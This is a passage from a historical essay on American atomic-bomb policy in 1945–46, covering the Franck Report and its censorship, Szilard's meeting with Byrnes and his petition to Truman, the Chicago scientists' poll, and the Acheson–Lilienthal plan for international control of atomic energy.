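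The committee badly underestimated the power of the first bombs. It expected that in ten years a bomb with perhaps 20 kilograms of active material might have the effect of 20,000 tons of TNT. In April, Groves had already estimated 5,000 to 20,000 tons for the bombs then in preparation (*Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, 1945). His report on the Trinity test, which Wellerstein includes in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, put the yield at 15,000 to 20,000 tons from about 6 kilograms (13½ pounds) of plutonium. Los Alamos had reached the committee's ten-year figure five weeks after the Franck Report, with less than a third of the material. Compartmentalisation clearly affected the committee's political advice. The committee doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's will to fight partly because it thought they would be small and inefficient.

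### Delivery and Compton's letter

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June to give it to Stimson in person. According to the museum, an aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of the city, and he had to leave the report with one of Stimson's assistants.

Compton, the committee's own laboratory director, sent the report to Stimson's office with a covering letter that urged Stimson to study it but also raised doubts about its recommendations. He objected that the report did not mention "the probable net saving of many lives" if the bomb ended the war sooner, or the possibility that, unless the bomb was used in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what the next one would be like. The first objection was not quite fair. The committee had acknowledged that a sudden attack might save American lives and had argued that the loss of confidence abroad might outweigh this,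 although it never tried to estimate how many lives were at stake.

Nobody knows whether Stimson read the Franck Report. His assistant George Harrison summarised its main points for him in a memorandum of 26 June, which Burr has published. By then two weeks had passed since Franck's visit, and the Interim Committee had confirmed its advice. Rabinowitch later recalled that people in Chicago felt surrounded by "a kind of soundproof wall". They could write to Washington or go there and talk to someone, but they never got a reaction.

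### The Scientific Panel's reply and the decision of 21 June

The limited reaction went to the Interim Committee instead. On 16 June the four members of the Scientific Panel submitted two pages over Oppenheimer's signature. *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) began with a principle that Franck could have accepted, that the first use of the bomb should help to improve international relations. It then added an obligation to save American lives in the war with Japan.

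The Scientific Panel first recommended that, before using the bomb, the United States tell Russia, France and China, as well as Britain, that it had made considerable progress, that the weapons might be ready for use in the present war, and that it would welcome suggestions on how to cooperate. This was close to what Bohr had wanted in 1944, but it came much later, when an attack was already being planned.

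The panel reported that their colleagues disagreed about how to use the bomb. Some wanted a purely technical demonstration, because they hoped to outlaw the weapon and feared that using it would weaken the American position in later negotiations. Others wanted immediate military use, because they thought it would save lives and improve the chances of preventing war altogether. The panel was closer to the second group. It could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The four men added that scientists had no special competence in political, social or military problems.

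At least one member of the panel, Compton, knew the Chicago argument well, since he had written the covering letter. The panel described the argument accurately but briefly, and left out the case for delay. The Interim Committee had asked the panel whether a demonstration could be as effective as bombing cities in persuading Japan to surrender. Von Hippel criticises this question, which left out the Franck committee's chief concern, what the Soviet Union would learn from a surprise attack.

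On 21 June the Interim Committee sided with the panel. It reaffirmed that the United States should use the bomb at the earliest opportunity, without warning, and on a war plant surrounded by other buildings. It also recommended revoking the clause of the Quebec Agreement that required Britain and the United States to get each other's consent before using the bomb.

The panel had advised inviting suggestions from allied governments, but the Interim Committee proposed only that Truman tell Stalin about the weapon when they met in July. Harrison told Stimson that many of the scientists wanted this whether or not they supported the Franck Report, and the committee agreed that later cooperation would depend on Soviet confidence. At Potsdam, Truman said even less than the committee had proposed, mentioning only an unusually powerful weapon.

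Ralph Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy and a member of the Interim Committee, then changed his mind. On 27 June he proposed giving Japan a preliminary warning so that the United States would keep its standing as a "great humanitarian nation". Gar Alperovitz cites evidence that Bard made the proposal to Truman in person. Barton Bernstein points out that Bard later denied any such meeting, and the White House appointment logs support his denial.

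### Would a demonstration have worked?

Officials had discussed a demonstration before Franck's committee met. *The Manhattan Project* lists the objections raised over lunch at the Interim Committee's meeting of 31 May. The bomb might be a dud. The Japanese might bring American prisoners of war into the target area, or shoot down the plane. And once Japan had seen the weapon, a later attack would have less shock value.

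The worries about prisoners and the plane apply only to a demonstration over Japan that the Americans announced in advance, not to the desert test with Allied observers that the Franck committee recommended. The risk of a dud was a more serious objection. In June nobody had yet exploded an atomic bomb, and a failure in front of foreign observers would have embarrassed the United States and encouraged Japan to hold out. The Trinity test removed most of that worry for the plutonium bomb, but by then the Interim Committee had already given its advice.

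The supply of bombs was a further difficulty. In a July telegram to Potsdam, Harrison promised one plutonium bomb by about 6 August, a second by about 24 August and perhaps three more in September. An untested uranium bomb would also be ready in early August. A demonstration would have used up one of the first two bombs. That would have been a serious loss, but the Americans did not plan to land on Kyushu until 1 November, so they had time for a demonstration, an ultimatum and an attack before any invasion, although people would have kept dying in the war in the meantime.

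The most persuasive practical objection to a demonstration is that it might not have convinced Japan's leaders. They could have called reports of a desert explosion a trick, or assumed that the Americans had only one bomb. Japan did not surrender until eight days after Hiroshima, and by then the United States had dropped a second atomic bomb and the Soviet Union had declared war. It's hard to believe that an explosion on empty ground would have done more by itself.

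So the panel was probably right that a demonstration would not have ended the war, but Franck and his colleagues had not said that it would. They doubted that even destroying a city would make Japan surrender, since ordinary bombing had already burned most of its large ones. They wanted a demonstration to help postwar negotiations. The panel answered that argument in one sentence, saying that military use might do more to prevent future wars. Compton explained in his letter that people would take the danger seriously only if they had seen it.

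Later events do not settle which side was right about that. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on control, as the Franck committee had feared, but the two countries had many other reasons to distrust each other. On 6 June, before the report existed, Stimson and Truman had decided that any nuclear partnership with Moscow would depend on settling disputes over Poland, Romania, Yugoslavia and Manchuria, and a demonstration would not have resolved those disputes.

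### What the censors removed

The public first read the report in May 1946, when the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published an incomplete version. Rabinowitch had asked for declassification in January, during the campaign for civilian control of atomic energy, and the Manhattan Project sent him a list of eight changes. *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) compares those changes with the original.

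Some of the changes had a plausible security reason. The censors removed references to thorium, which Groves was secretly trying to buy up around the world. They also lowered the bomb's stated destructiveness from "a million times" that of a rocket to a thousand times, probably because the larger figure hinted at a hydrogen bomb.

Other cuts were political. The censors removed the statement that the way the United States first revealed the bomb could be of "fateful importance", and the warning that a surprise attack might destroy all chance of an agreement. They also removed the closing appeal to treat the use of the bomb as a matter of long-range national policy. The committee had asked that the decision not be left to "military tacticians alone", but the printed text referred to considerations of military tactics instead. Wellerstein suspects this change was a sign of irritation.

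The *Bulletin* version also lacks the passage on the two stages of production, which contained much of the reasoning for delay. Most of that passage was not on the list of changes, and Wellerstein could not establish who cut it. Its absence may be one reason people remember the report only as a plea for a demonstration.

The censors tried hardest to hide one sentence, though it contained nothing of military value. It followed the statement that fear of Germany had been the reason for building the bomb. They typed over it with x's and then crossed it out in ink. In 2014 Wellerstein found an original copy in the National Archives and managed to read the sentence. The committee had written that early, unannounced use "might cause other nations to regard us as a nascent Germany". He is unsure only of the word "nascent".

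### Comparison with Bohr's attempt

Franck's committee asked for more than the private conversation Bohr had wanted. It wanted the government to give up a military plan, at least until it had shown the bomb to the world. The committee sent its report through the regular channel that Bohr had avoided, from the laboratory director to the Secretary of War. This spared its members the suspicion that fell on Bohr, but it also let Compton attach his objections and let Stimson's staff decide when he heard about the report. The committee finished eight weeks before Hiroshima, and five days after Stimson had brought Truman the advice to bomb without warning. There is no sign that the report reached Truman, whose decision it was. The Interim Committee rejected the report's main proposal on the Scientific Panel's advice, and within weeks Szilard was gathering signatures for a petition to the President.

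## Szilard's meeting with Byrnes and the petition to Truman

Szilard had been trying to reach the President since March 1945, before he joined Franck's committee. He had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933, had drafted Einstein's letter to Roosevelt in 1939, and was now the Met Lab's chief physicist. He recalled in *Reminiscences* (1968) that he began to ask what the work was for when Germany was nearly beaten. Although he came to oppose using the bomb, in January 1944 he had argued that the United States had to use it during the war, according to *Leo Szilard*, a page from the US Department of Energy's technical information office (OSTI).

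### The memorandum of March 1945

Szilard saw no point in raising the matter with Groves, Conant or Bush, and secrecy kept him from approaching anyone lower in the government, so he turned to the President. He wrote a memorandum and asked Einstein for a letter of introduction, though he could tell Einstein only that there was trouble ahead. Einstein dated the letter 25 March.

In the memorandum, Szilard warned that revealing the bomb would probably start an arms race with Russia and that the United States could lose its lead very quickly. A country starting from scratch could use common uranium instead of the rare form and, within six years, accumulate bombs equal to ten million tons of TNT for about $500 million. One sudden attack could then destroy most major American cities. Thirty million Americans lived in cities of more than 250,000 people, which left the United States more exposed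 than most countries.

Szilard listed six questions for the government to decide. One was whether to delay the "demonstration" of the bomb and its use against Japan until the United States was better placed to negotiate controls. Another was whether Russia would be more likely to cooperate if the Americans worked for two years on modern production methods and gained an overwhelming superiority. Bohr had warned that same month that an approach from such a position would look like coercion. Szilard was thinking about bargaining power, as Byrnes would in May, and was not yet making a moral protest.

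Szilard also wanted a small cabinet committee that scientists could address directly. He argued that only the people working on the bomb could judge what the situation would be in a few years. That was a fair claim about the technology, but the scientists had no special knowledge of what Russia would accept.

### The meeting at Spartanburg

Eleanor Roosevelt gave Szilard an appointment for 8 May. He then showed the memorandum to Arthur Compton, expecting a scolding for going outside official channels, but Compton said he hoped the President would read it. Minutes later, Compton's assistant came to Szilard's office and told him that President Roosevelt had died.

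Szilard knew nobody who could reach Truman, though he knew plenty of people who could have reached Roosevelt. He reasoned that such a large project must employ somebody from Kansas City, where Truman had started in politics, and three days later he had an appointment at the White House. A timeline from Stanford University dates the visit to 25 May. Szilard took Walter Bartky, the Met Lab's associate director, with him. Truman's appointments secretary, Matthew Connelly, read the memorandum and admitted that a request through Kansas City had made him suspicious. He said Truman wanted them to see James Byrnes in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The chemist Harold Urey joined them on the overnight train.

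Szilard and his companions did not understand why Truman had chosen Byrnes, who seemed to be a private citizen, and they wondered whether he would run atomic energy after the war. Szilard did not know that Byrnes was one of the few people whose opinion could still affect how the bomb was used. Byrnes was already Truman's representative on the Interim Committee, which would discuss that question a few days later.

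This account of the meeting is Szilard's, taped about fifteen years later, when Byrnes's reasoning still astonished him. The two men first disagreed about how soon Russia could have a bomb. Byrnes said Groves had told him there was no uranium in Russia. Szilard replied that only rich ore was scarce. He said mining companies had ignored poor ore because the radium in it was not worth the cost, but a bomb programme could use it, and a country as large as Russia almost certainly had some. Byrnes's later memoir, *Speaking Frankly*, suggests that he was not persuaded. According to Szilard's summary, Byrnes wrote that as secretary of state he had gathered estimates of seven to fifteen years for a Russian bomb, and thought they should be revised upwards. Russia built its first bomb in four years.

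Szilard also argued against testing the bomb before the government had settled its postwar policy, because a successful test could not stay secret. Byrnes answered that the project had cost two billion dollars and that Congress would want to know what it had got for the money before paying for more atomic research. Szilard came to think Byrnes was right, at least about secrecy. He said later that governments make policy only under pressure, and that a secret bomb would have put no pressure on them. This concession also counts against the Franck committee's argument for delay.

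Byrnes and Szilard disagreed most about how the bomb would affect Russia. Byrnes was worried about the Soviet troops in Hungary and Romania and thought Russia might be "more manageable" if American military power impressed it. He reminded Szilard that he came from Hungary and would not want the Russians to stay there indefinitely. Szilard did not want that, but he was thinking of an arms race that could destroy both America and Russia, and the remark offended his sense of proportion. Byrnes's prediction was wrong, since Soviet troops stayed in Hungary and Romania after Hiroshima. But Szilard had no solution to offer for eastern Europe, which Byrnes would have to deal with as the next secretary of state.

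*Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2016) says that Byrnes flatly refused to share the memorandum with Truman. Szilard mentioned no such refusal, and Truman's secretary had already read the memorandum.

On his way back to Chicago, Szilard saw Oppenheimer, who was in Washington for the Interim Committee's meeting. Oppenheimer told him that the bomb would make a very big bang but had no military significance. He did not share Szilard's objection to using it on cities, and he thought the Russians would understand if the Americans told them beforehand. Szilard replied, "They'll understand it only too well."

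The Army was furious about the trip. Groves told Bartky that Szilard had seriously violated the security rules, because he had given Byrnes a secret paper and Byrnes had no idea how to look after it. The complaint was odd, since Byrnes was a member of the Interim Committee. Szilard believed that Compton set up Franck's committee to calm the uproar.

### Two versions of the petition

By early July the Interim Committee had rejected the Franck Report's main proposal, and Szilard no longer expected to stop the bombing. When the Army forbade the Met Lab to telephone Los Alamos, he guessed that a test was near. He decided that scientists should at least put their opposition on record, and that they should object on moral grounds because the Franck Report had argued from expediency.

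Szilard explained his reasoning in a letter he circulated with the petition, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*. He thought it mattered that many scientists go "clearly and unmistakably on record", however small the chance of influencing events. He pointed out that many Americans blamed individual Germans for not protesting against their country's acts, even though those Germans would have risked life and liberty by protesting. The scientists, he argued, risked only their superiors' displeasure. They also had a special responsibility, because the rest of the public did not know there was a choice to make.

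The first version, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945), is dated 3 July. Szilard ended it by asking Truman to rule that the United States "shall not, in the present phase of the war" use atomic bombs. In the body he was less absolute, writing that an attack could not be justified, at least not unless the United States had first announced its surrender terms and given Japan a chance to accept them. If Japan still refused, the country might have to re-examine its position. He also described the bombs as "primarily a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities" and added that American aircraft were already using methods on Japan that the American public had condemned when Germany used them on England.

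Fifty-nine people at the Met Lab signed the petition. They included all the leading physicists and many of the leading biologists, but the chemists were conspicuously missing. When Szilard asked why, the chemists told him the only question was whether using the bomb would save more lives than continuing the war without it. He had heard arguments of that kind in Germany, and they disturbed him. Other colleagues said they would sign something milder.

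The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (17 July 1945), dropped the passages on ruthlessness and on German bombing. Szilard now accepted that the United States might "in certain circumstances" be forced to use the bomb if Japan refused published terms. He asked Truman not to use it unless the terms had been made public in detail and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender, and even then to decide in the light of the moral responsibilities involved. He also added two paragraphs arguing that rival powers with uncontrolled atomic weapons would put American cities in constant danger, and that America's lead obliged it to show restraint.

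Seventy people, including Szilard, signed this version, eleven more than the first. Szilard did not think the small increase was significant, but the group of signers had changed. About twenty of the 70 worked in chemistry. If chemists had really stayed away from the first version, then several of the people who signed it did not sign the second.

The milder text was also harder to dismiss as pacifism. According to *False Dissenters* (American Diplomacy, 2001), Compton dismissed it that way anyway, and his summaries gave rise to the myth that Szilard's petition and the Franck Report opposed any atomic attack on Japan. The myth has some basis in the closing request of the 3 July version, but none in the final text.

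In exchange, Szilard gave up the flat refusal he had wanted on record. He also gave the government a condition it could say it had met. On 26 July the United States, Britain and China published surrender terms in the Potsdam Declaration, which offered Japanese soldiers the chance to go home to peaceful lives. Japan did not accept the terms. Szilard could have objected that the declaration did not mention the atomic bomb or the future of the emperor, but his petition had asked for neither. The rewriting also took two weeks, and by 17 July Truman was in Potsdam.

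### Oak Ridge and Los Alamos

Eugene Wigner, a physicist who signed the petition in Chicago, took a copy to Oak Ridge. It spread quickly there until the Army stopped it, on the grounds that it implied a usable bomb was almost ready. Gest, who had signed at Oak Ridge, went through the originals in the National Archives decades later. His paper, *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, reports 67 Oak Ridge signatures, rather than the 88 given in an earlier history.

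The Oak Ridge signers had their own text, which was closer to the Franck Report than to Szilard's and did not mention surrender terms. The signers wanted the United States to describe and demonstrate the weapon before using it without restriction, and to give Japan time to consider the consequences of fighting on. They thought this would make the bomb more effective in the war and help prevent future wars. Gest also found 18 signatures on a petition of 13 July. He counts about 152 signers in all, but the total is uncertain because the petitions survive as many separate sheets, some unsigned.

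The physicist Edward Teller was supposed to circulate the petition at Los Alamos but did not. He said much later that Oppenheimer had talked him out of it by arguing that scientists knew too little about politics to meddle in it. Teller said he was ashamed of having listened, but the historian Martin Sherwin, whom Gest cites, found evidence that he had agreed with Oppenheimer at the time. Compartmentalisation also reduced the number of possible signers, since many of the project's workers did not know they were building a bomb.

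### From Szilard to Stimson's office

Szilard wanted to send the petition to the White House outside the Army's channels. Several colleagues, above all Franck, said they would sign only if it went through them. Szilard gave way and regretted it. (Franck's name is not among the 70 on the final version. Of his committee, only Szilard and J. J. Nickson signed it.)

On 19 July Szilard gave the petition to Compton and asked him to forward it to the President through the War Department. On 24 July Compton urged speed in passing it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who ran the Manhattan Project's production side under Groves. Nichols sent it to Groves the next day. Szilard understood that Groves would send it straight to Potsdam, but Groves kept it until 1 August, when a messenger took it to Stimson's office. Stimson's assistant George Harrison put it in the secret files.

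The War Department's order to drop the first bomb as soon as the weather allowed, after about 3 August, is also dated 25 July. The petition could have reached Truman before the order, but it took six days to get from Szilard to Groves. Groves's own delay came after the order, but it still mattered because Truman could have called off the attack at any time before 6 August.

Nichols had advised Groves to forward the papers to Truman "with the proper comments". He thought this would keep the scientists in proper channels, and he believed that the petitions written in response to Szilard's, together with the other papers, generally supported the plans for using the bomb. The petitions Gest found do not seem to support that reading, since all of them asked for some step before unrestricted use.

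Gordon Arneson, the Interim Committee's secretary, recorded the official reasons for not forwarding the petition in a memorandum of May 1946. He wrote that the proper authorities had already settled the question of use, that the scientists had been able to express their views through the Scientific Panel, and that the President was out of the country. The panel had itself endorsed military use, and officials then treated its existence as grounds for not passing on the views of people who disagreed with it.

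Truman almost certainly did not see the petition before Hiroshima. In *Secret Revealed After 18 Years*, the journalists Knebel and Bailey concluded from the declassified files in 1963 that the scientists' petitions had never reached him. They found only a few dissents that apparently had reached him, including a letter from O. C. Brewster, who worked on atomic production. Gest found no later comment by Truman or Stimson on the petition. Truman probably heard of it afterwards. When Szilard told the White House in August that he meant to publish the text, Connelly replied by telegram that the matter had gone to the President for decision.

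Truman also knew about the alternatives. His adviser Clark Clifford wrote that Truman told him he had considered a demonstration and decided it would not be enough. The petition would still have shown Truman how many of the bomb's makers had moral objections.

### The Chicago poll

Compton had sent Nichols a poll along with the petition. At Compton's request, Farrington Daniels, the Met Lab's director, had asked the scientists to choose among five ways of using the new weapons. Section chiefs showed the questions to their groups, and each voter put the number of their choice in an envelope. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) reports 150 votes, about two-thirds of those eligible, which implies that roughly 225 to 250 people could vote.

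| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the bomb in the way most effective militarily for a prompt surrender at minimum cost in American lives | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States before Japanese representatives, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
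| 4. Hold a public experimental demonstration, but make no military use of the bomb | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the weapon as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Nichols added the first two options and later wrote that 61 per cent favoured using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. In 1960, *U.S. News & World Report* added the second and third and found that 72 per cent favoured a demonstration followed by a chance to surrender. Mitchell (2025), in *On July 4, 1945*, claims that more than 80 per cent wanted only a demonstration, which requires adding options two, three and four.

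Everyone's argument depends on the 69 people who chose option two, but nobody knows what they thought a "military demonstration in Japan" was. It could mean an explosion over an empty area or an attack on a military target with people in it. Compton told Nichols that he preferred this option himself. A month earlier, he and the rest of the Scientific Panel had endorsed direct military use, so he may well have understood the option as an attack.

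On either reading, the poll does not support the plan the Army carried out. Only 15 per cent chose immediate use with no further condition, while 72 per cent wanted a pause after the first display so that Japan could surrender. The order of 25 July provided for more bombs as soon as they were ready, and the second fell three days after the first. But the poll also does not support the claim that the scientists opposed any use of the bomb in the war, since only 13 per cent chose options that ruled it out. None of the options mentioned publishing surrender terms, so the poll did not measure support for the petition's main request.

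The date of the vote is uncertain. Daniels's memorandum, as Atomic Archive reproduces it, gives "Thursday afternoon, July 18". That can't be right, because the *Notes of the Interim Committee Meeting* show that Thursday was 19 July. Histories usually give 12 July, which was also a Thursday. The difference matters a little because the Trinity test had not yet taken place on 12 July, but by the 18th it had succeeded and the final petition was ready.

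### Groves and the signers

Groves had distrusted Szilard from the start. In *General Leslie Groves's Interview* (Voices of the Manhattan Project), he recalled that Conant had warned him to expect trouble from Szilard, who resented Conant and Bush and wanted scientists to run the project.

On 4 July 1945, the date of Szilard's covering letter, Groves wrote to Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser and once Szilard's employer at Oxford. He asked what Szilard had talked about when he and Cherwell met in Washington in May 1943. Dannen (1995) explains in *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* that Groves could have charged Szilard under the Espionage Act if he had disclosed anything secret. Groves's letter shows that this search for evidence began a month before the bombings, although the museum's account places it after them. Cherwell replied on 12 July that Szilard had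 always had "a bee in his bonnet" about the international consequences, but that his security had been "good to the point of brusqueness". Szilard had even refused to discuss a point arising from their own work at Oxford.

After Hiroshima, Szilard got the petition declassified, and Groves had it classified again. In a letter dated 27 August and stamped secret, an intelligence officer explained that readers might conclude there had been dissension in the project. Szilard noted that the Army defined "secret" to include anything that might injure the prestige of a government activity. The petition stayed classified until the late 1950s.

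Two undated lists of the signers survive in the same archive file as the petition. Dannen, who published the names, thinks one dates from late 1945 and the other from late 1946. The lists sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important", and often give the date the person left the project. Dannen infers that officials used the lists for retaliation. This is plausible, and the museum reports that few signers went on working in the weapons industry, often because they could not get a security clearance. But others stayed away because they objected to the work, and the wartime laboratories were shrinking anyway, so the departure dates prove little by themselves. No document yet connects a particular dismissal to a signature.

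### Channel, timing and result

In May Szilard asked for delay and for a cabinet committee that would listen to scientists. He reached Byrnes about ten weeks before Hiroshima and just before the Interim Committee gave its advice, which was better timing than the Franck committee's. Byrnes could not make the decision himself, but Truman trusted him. He heard Szilard's case and disagreed with it, so the attempt did not fail because a gatekeeper blocked it.

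In July Szilard asked for less than he had when he met Byrnes, and far more people supported him, but he had far less time. Only Truman could grant the request, and the petition had to pass through Compton, Nichols, Groves and Stimson's office to reach him. It stopped at Stimson's office, five days before the bombing of Hiroshima. Neither the meeting nor the petition changed how the United States used the bomb. Szilard had hoped at least to put the scientists' opposition on record, and he did, but Groves kept that record from the public for more than a decade.

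## From the Acheson–Lilienthal Report to the Baruch Plan

Seven months after he signed the Scientific Panel's advice on using the bomb, Oppenheimer got a much better chance to influence policy, because the State Department asked for his help. In November 1945 Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada had jointly called for international control of atomic energy. The American, British and Soviet foreign ministers proposed a United Nations commission on the subject in Moscow that December, and the General Assembly created the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946. The American delegate would need a plan to present to the commission.

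### The committee and its board of consultants

On 7 January 1946 James Byrnes, now secretary of state, appointed a committee of five under Dean Acheson, the under secretary. The other members were Bush, Conant, Groves and John McCloy, a former assistant secretary of war. Byrnes asked them to study what safeguards would protect the United States. They decided they could not judge safeguards without a plan for them to fit, and on 23 January they appointed a board of consultants to write one.

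David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency, chaired the board. Three members were company executives: Chester Barnard of New Jersey Bell Telephone, Charles Thomas of the chemical firm Monsanto, and Harry Winne of General Electric. Oppenheimer was the only physicist. The five men worked on almost nothing else for more than seven weeks. They visited Oak Ridge and Los Alamos and had unlimited access to information, which few people in the Manhattan Project had ever had. At first they expected only to list alternatives, but by 16 March they had agreed on a single plan, which Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) set out in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*. Most people call it the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

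*The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) describes Oppenheimer as the lead technical adviser and primary author of the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. The board presented its findings as unanimous, but Oppenheimer had also helped write two of the studies it relied on: the Scientific Panel's survey of peaceful uses of atomic energy and a report on which atomic secrets the government could release. Summerscales quotes Alex Wellerstein, who traces the report's philosophy to Oppenheimer's belief that control had to rest on something other than secrecy.

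### Why inspection alone would fail

Many early proposals began with a ban on atomic weapons and inspectors to enforce it. The board started from the same idea but gave it up. Most of the work is the same whether a country wants electricity or bombs. It has to mine uranium, refine it and run reactors either way, so inspectors would have to work out what the operators intended.

Inspectors would also have to watch every stage between the ore and the weapon, because no single checkpoint was reliable enough. They would need to know as much as the people running the plants, in a field that was changing quickly. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report pointed out that nobody can look intelligently for a factory whose principle of design he has never heard of.

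The board gave even more weight to the human difficulties. It cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, one of the types used to separate uranium at Oak Ridge, would need 300 inspectors. Inspectors would have to question staff of every rank, keep track of where scientists and probably students were working, and look into industrial secrets. The board thought Americans would resent this as much as anyone. It also doubted that able scientists would want the job, and compared the likely recruits to the men who had joined prohibition squads. Every inspection would imply that the host government was cheating, and governments that suspected one another would have reason to start secret programmes.

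The board's reasoning implied that the Franck committee's scheme of accounting for every pound of uranium was hopeless as long as national governments ran the plants. This was a prediction about how officials and inspectors would behave in a system nobody had yet tried. The board still considered inspection vital, but wanted a control system that needed less of it.

### Safe and dangerous activities

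The board thought the problem was manageable because uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can also yield bomb material, but only with a fairly large amount of uranium. The board's geological advisers believed that rich deposits of both occurred only in special conditions, so an international body would have a limited area to survey. This assessment was too optimistic. Szilard had told Byrnes in 1945 that a bomb programme could use poor ore. By the 1950s, according to Summerscales, uranium had proved so abundant that controlling the mines was no longer workable.

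The board called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: obtaining the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, and turning that material into a weapon. It put four activities in this class:

- prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium
- enriching uranium, which means raising its share of uranium-235
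- running reactors that make plutonium, and the plants that extract it
- research on atomic explosives

Nations and private firms could do the rest, some of it under licence. They could use radioactive tracers in medicine and industry and run small research reactors that held too little material for a bomb. Large power reactors were a marginal case, which the board was willing to license if their fuel was hard to use in weapons and someone supervised their design and operation. It estimated that a country diverting the fuel from one such reactor would need two or three years to make a few bombs.

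These power reactors would depend on the dangerous plants for their fuel. For each kilowatt they generated, a plutonium-producing reactor would generate about one kilowatt too, so roughly half of all atomic power would remain an international monopoly. The board also expected the line between safe and dangerous activities to move as the technology changed, and wanted the international body to keep reviewing it.

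### What the Atomic Development Authority would own

A new United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, would control all the dangerous activities. It would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, and run the mines and refineries. It would own the stockpiles, take over plants such as Oak Ridge and Hanford, and build others. The Authority could lease fuel to nations, but would keep title to all the fissionable material it produced. It would also do its own research on atomic explosives, because the board wanted it to be the first to learn of any new danger.

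Under the board's plan, any uranium mine that did not belong to the Authority was a violation, so inspectors would not have to show that someone meant to use the ore in bombs, as they would under a ban. Barnard and colleagues thought this was the plan's great advantage, because it is easier to notice an operation that should not exist than to detect the misuse of a lawful one.

Much of the remaining inspection would happen in the course of other work. Engineers from the Authority would see what was going on at licensed reactors when they visited to give technical advice. Geologists would search the world for ore and need the right to return to any region. If the Authority suspected a violation somewhere it had no right to enter, it could take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the government concerned to let the Authority's staff in.

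The board left many questions to later negotiation, including how to compensate countries for their ore, which mines to work first and how to distribute the electricity. It suggested that a United Nations organ oversee the Authority, perhaps the Security Council, where the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China each had a veto.

### Seizure as a warning

Each of the Authority's plants would have to be in some country, and the board admitted that no United Nations guard could hold a plant against that country's army. It therefore proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles among nations so that none had a decisive advantage. A government that seized a plant on its territory would reveal that it was preparing for war well before it had a bomb. Other countries would have similar plants of their own and could respond by making bombs.

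The existing situation gave other countries much less security. The board pointed out that every important plant was in the United States, so other countries could only trust American good intentions or start secret programmes of their own.

Bernard Baruch, who later presented the American proposal at the United Nations, estimated in his speech *The Baruch Plan* (1946) that a country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, but one that seized an international plant might need only twelve months, or less if it had prepared in secret. Spreading the plants would therefore bring the Soviet Union closer to a bomb if it chose to break the agreement. The board accepted some loss of American advantage because it expected the American position to change profoundly within five to twenty years anyway.

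The warning would also be useless unless other governments acted on it. On 5 April 1946 Oppenheimer explained the plan at Baruch's home. John Hancock, a member of Baruch's delegation, noted in a *Memorandum of Conversation* that Oppenheimer had great faith that the American people would respond quickly to a violation. Hancock did not share that faith. He recalled that everyone had known Germany and Japan were rearming and nobody had prepared, and he doubted that Americans would make an atomic attack because another country had broken the rules. He called this the crux of the issue, and the design of the Authority could not settle it.

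### Denaturing and its limits

The power reactors that the board wanted to license would use denatured fuel. Denaturing means mixing uranium-235 or plutonium with another isotope of the same element, so that the mixture still works in a reactor but cannot readily be used in a bomb. Isotopes of an element differ in weight but behave the same chemically, so ordinary chemistry cannot separate them. The Franck committee had relayed the same idea in 1945.

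Barnard and colleagues wrote that there was no known way to make an effective bomb from denatured material without first removing the added isotope. Removing it would take considerable skill and complex installations, though smaller ones than those at Oak Ridge or Hanford. They warned that later discoveries might change this. They could not publish the technical facts, which were secret, and after the report's release on 28 March some readers took denaturing to be a complete safeguard against the bomb.

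Groves then called together project scientists to correct the impression. The twelve who signed the resulting statement included Oppenheimer and Thomas from the board, as well as Arthur Compton, Farrington Daniels and Glenn Seaborg. Their statement, which appears in the Department of State's press release of 9 April, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), was much more cautious than the report. They wrote that in some cases denatured material could still make a bomb, though a much less effective one. A country would probably need between one and three years to build a separation plant and process enough material for a significant number of bombs, but only some months if it already had the plant. The scientists concluded that it would be unwise to count on denaturing for as much as a year's delay unless there was reasonable assurance that no such plants existed.

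The board had never proposed to rely on denaturing alone, so the correction left the Authority's proposed monopoly intact. But if denatured fuel was not safe, the Authority would have to supervise power reactors much more closely or run them itself. Nations would then have less to gain from joining and less reason to accept the monopoly. In his June speech, Baruch said the public had apparently overestimated denaturing as a safety measure.

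### When the United States would give up its bombs

The board planned the finished system in detail but gave no timetable for reaching it. Once the plan was fully in operation, no nation would legally own atomic weapons or the means of making them. Until then, the United States would keep its bombs, plants and stockpiles, handing them over in stages. The Authority's first task would be to gain control of raw materials around the world, so other countries would have to admit its geologists while the Americans still had their weapons.

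Acheson's committee wrote in its covering letter of 17 March that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when it made the proposal, or even when the Authority began work. It would have to stop "at some stage", and the American government would decide when in the light of its own security. The committee also offered reassurance about secrets, estimating that the first disclosures might save a well-equipped rival up to a year on a five-year programme. The board added that the United States would still be in a favourable position if the plan collapsed halfway.

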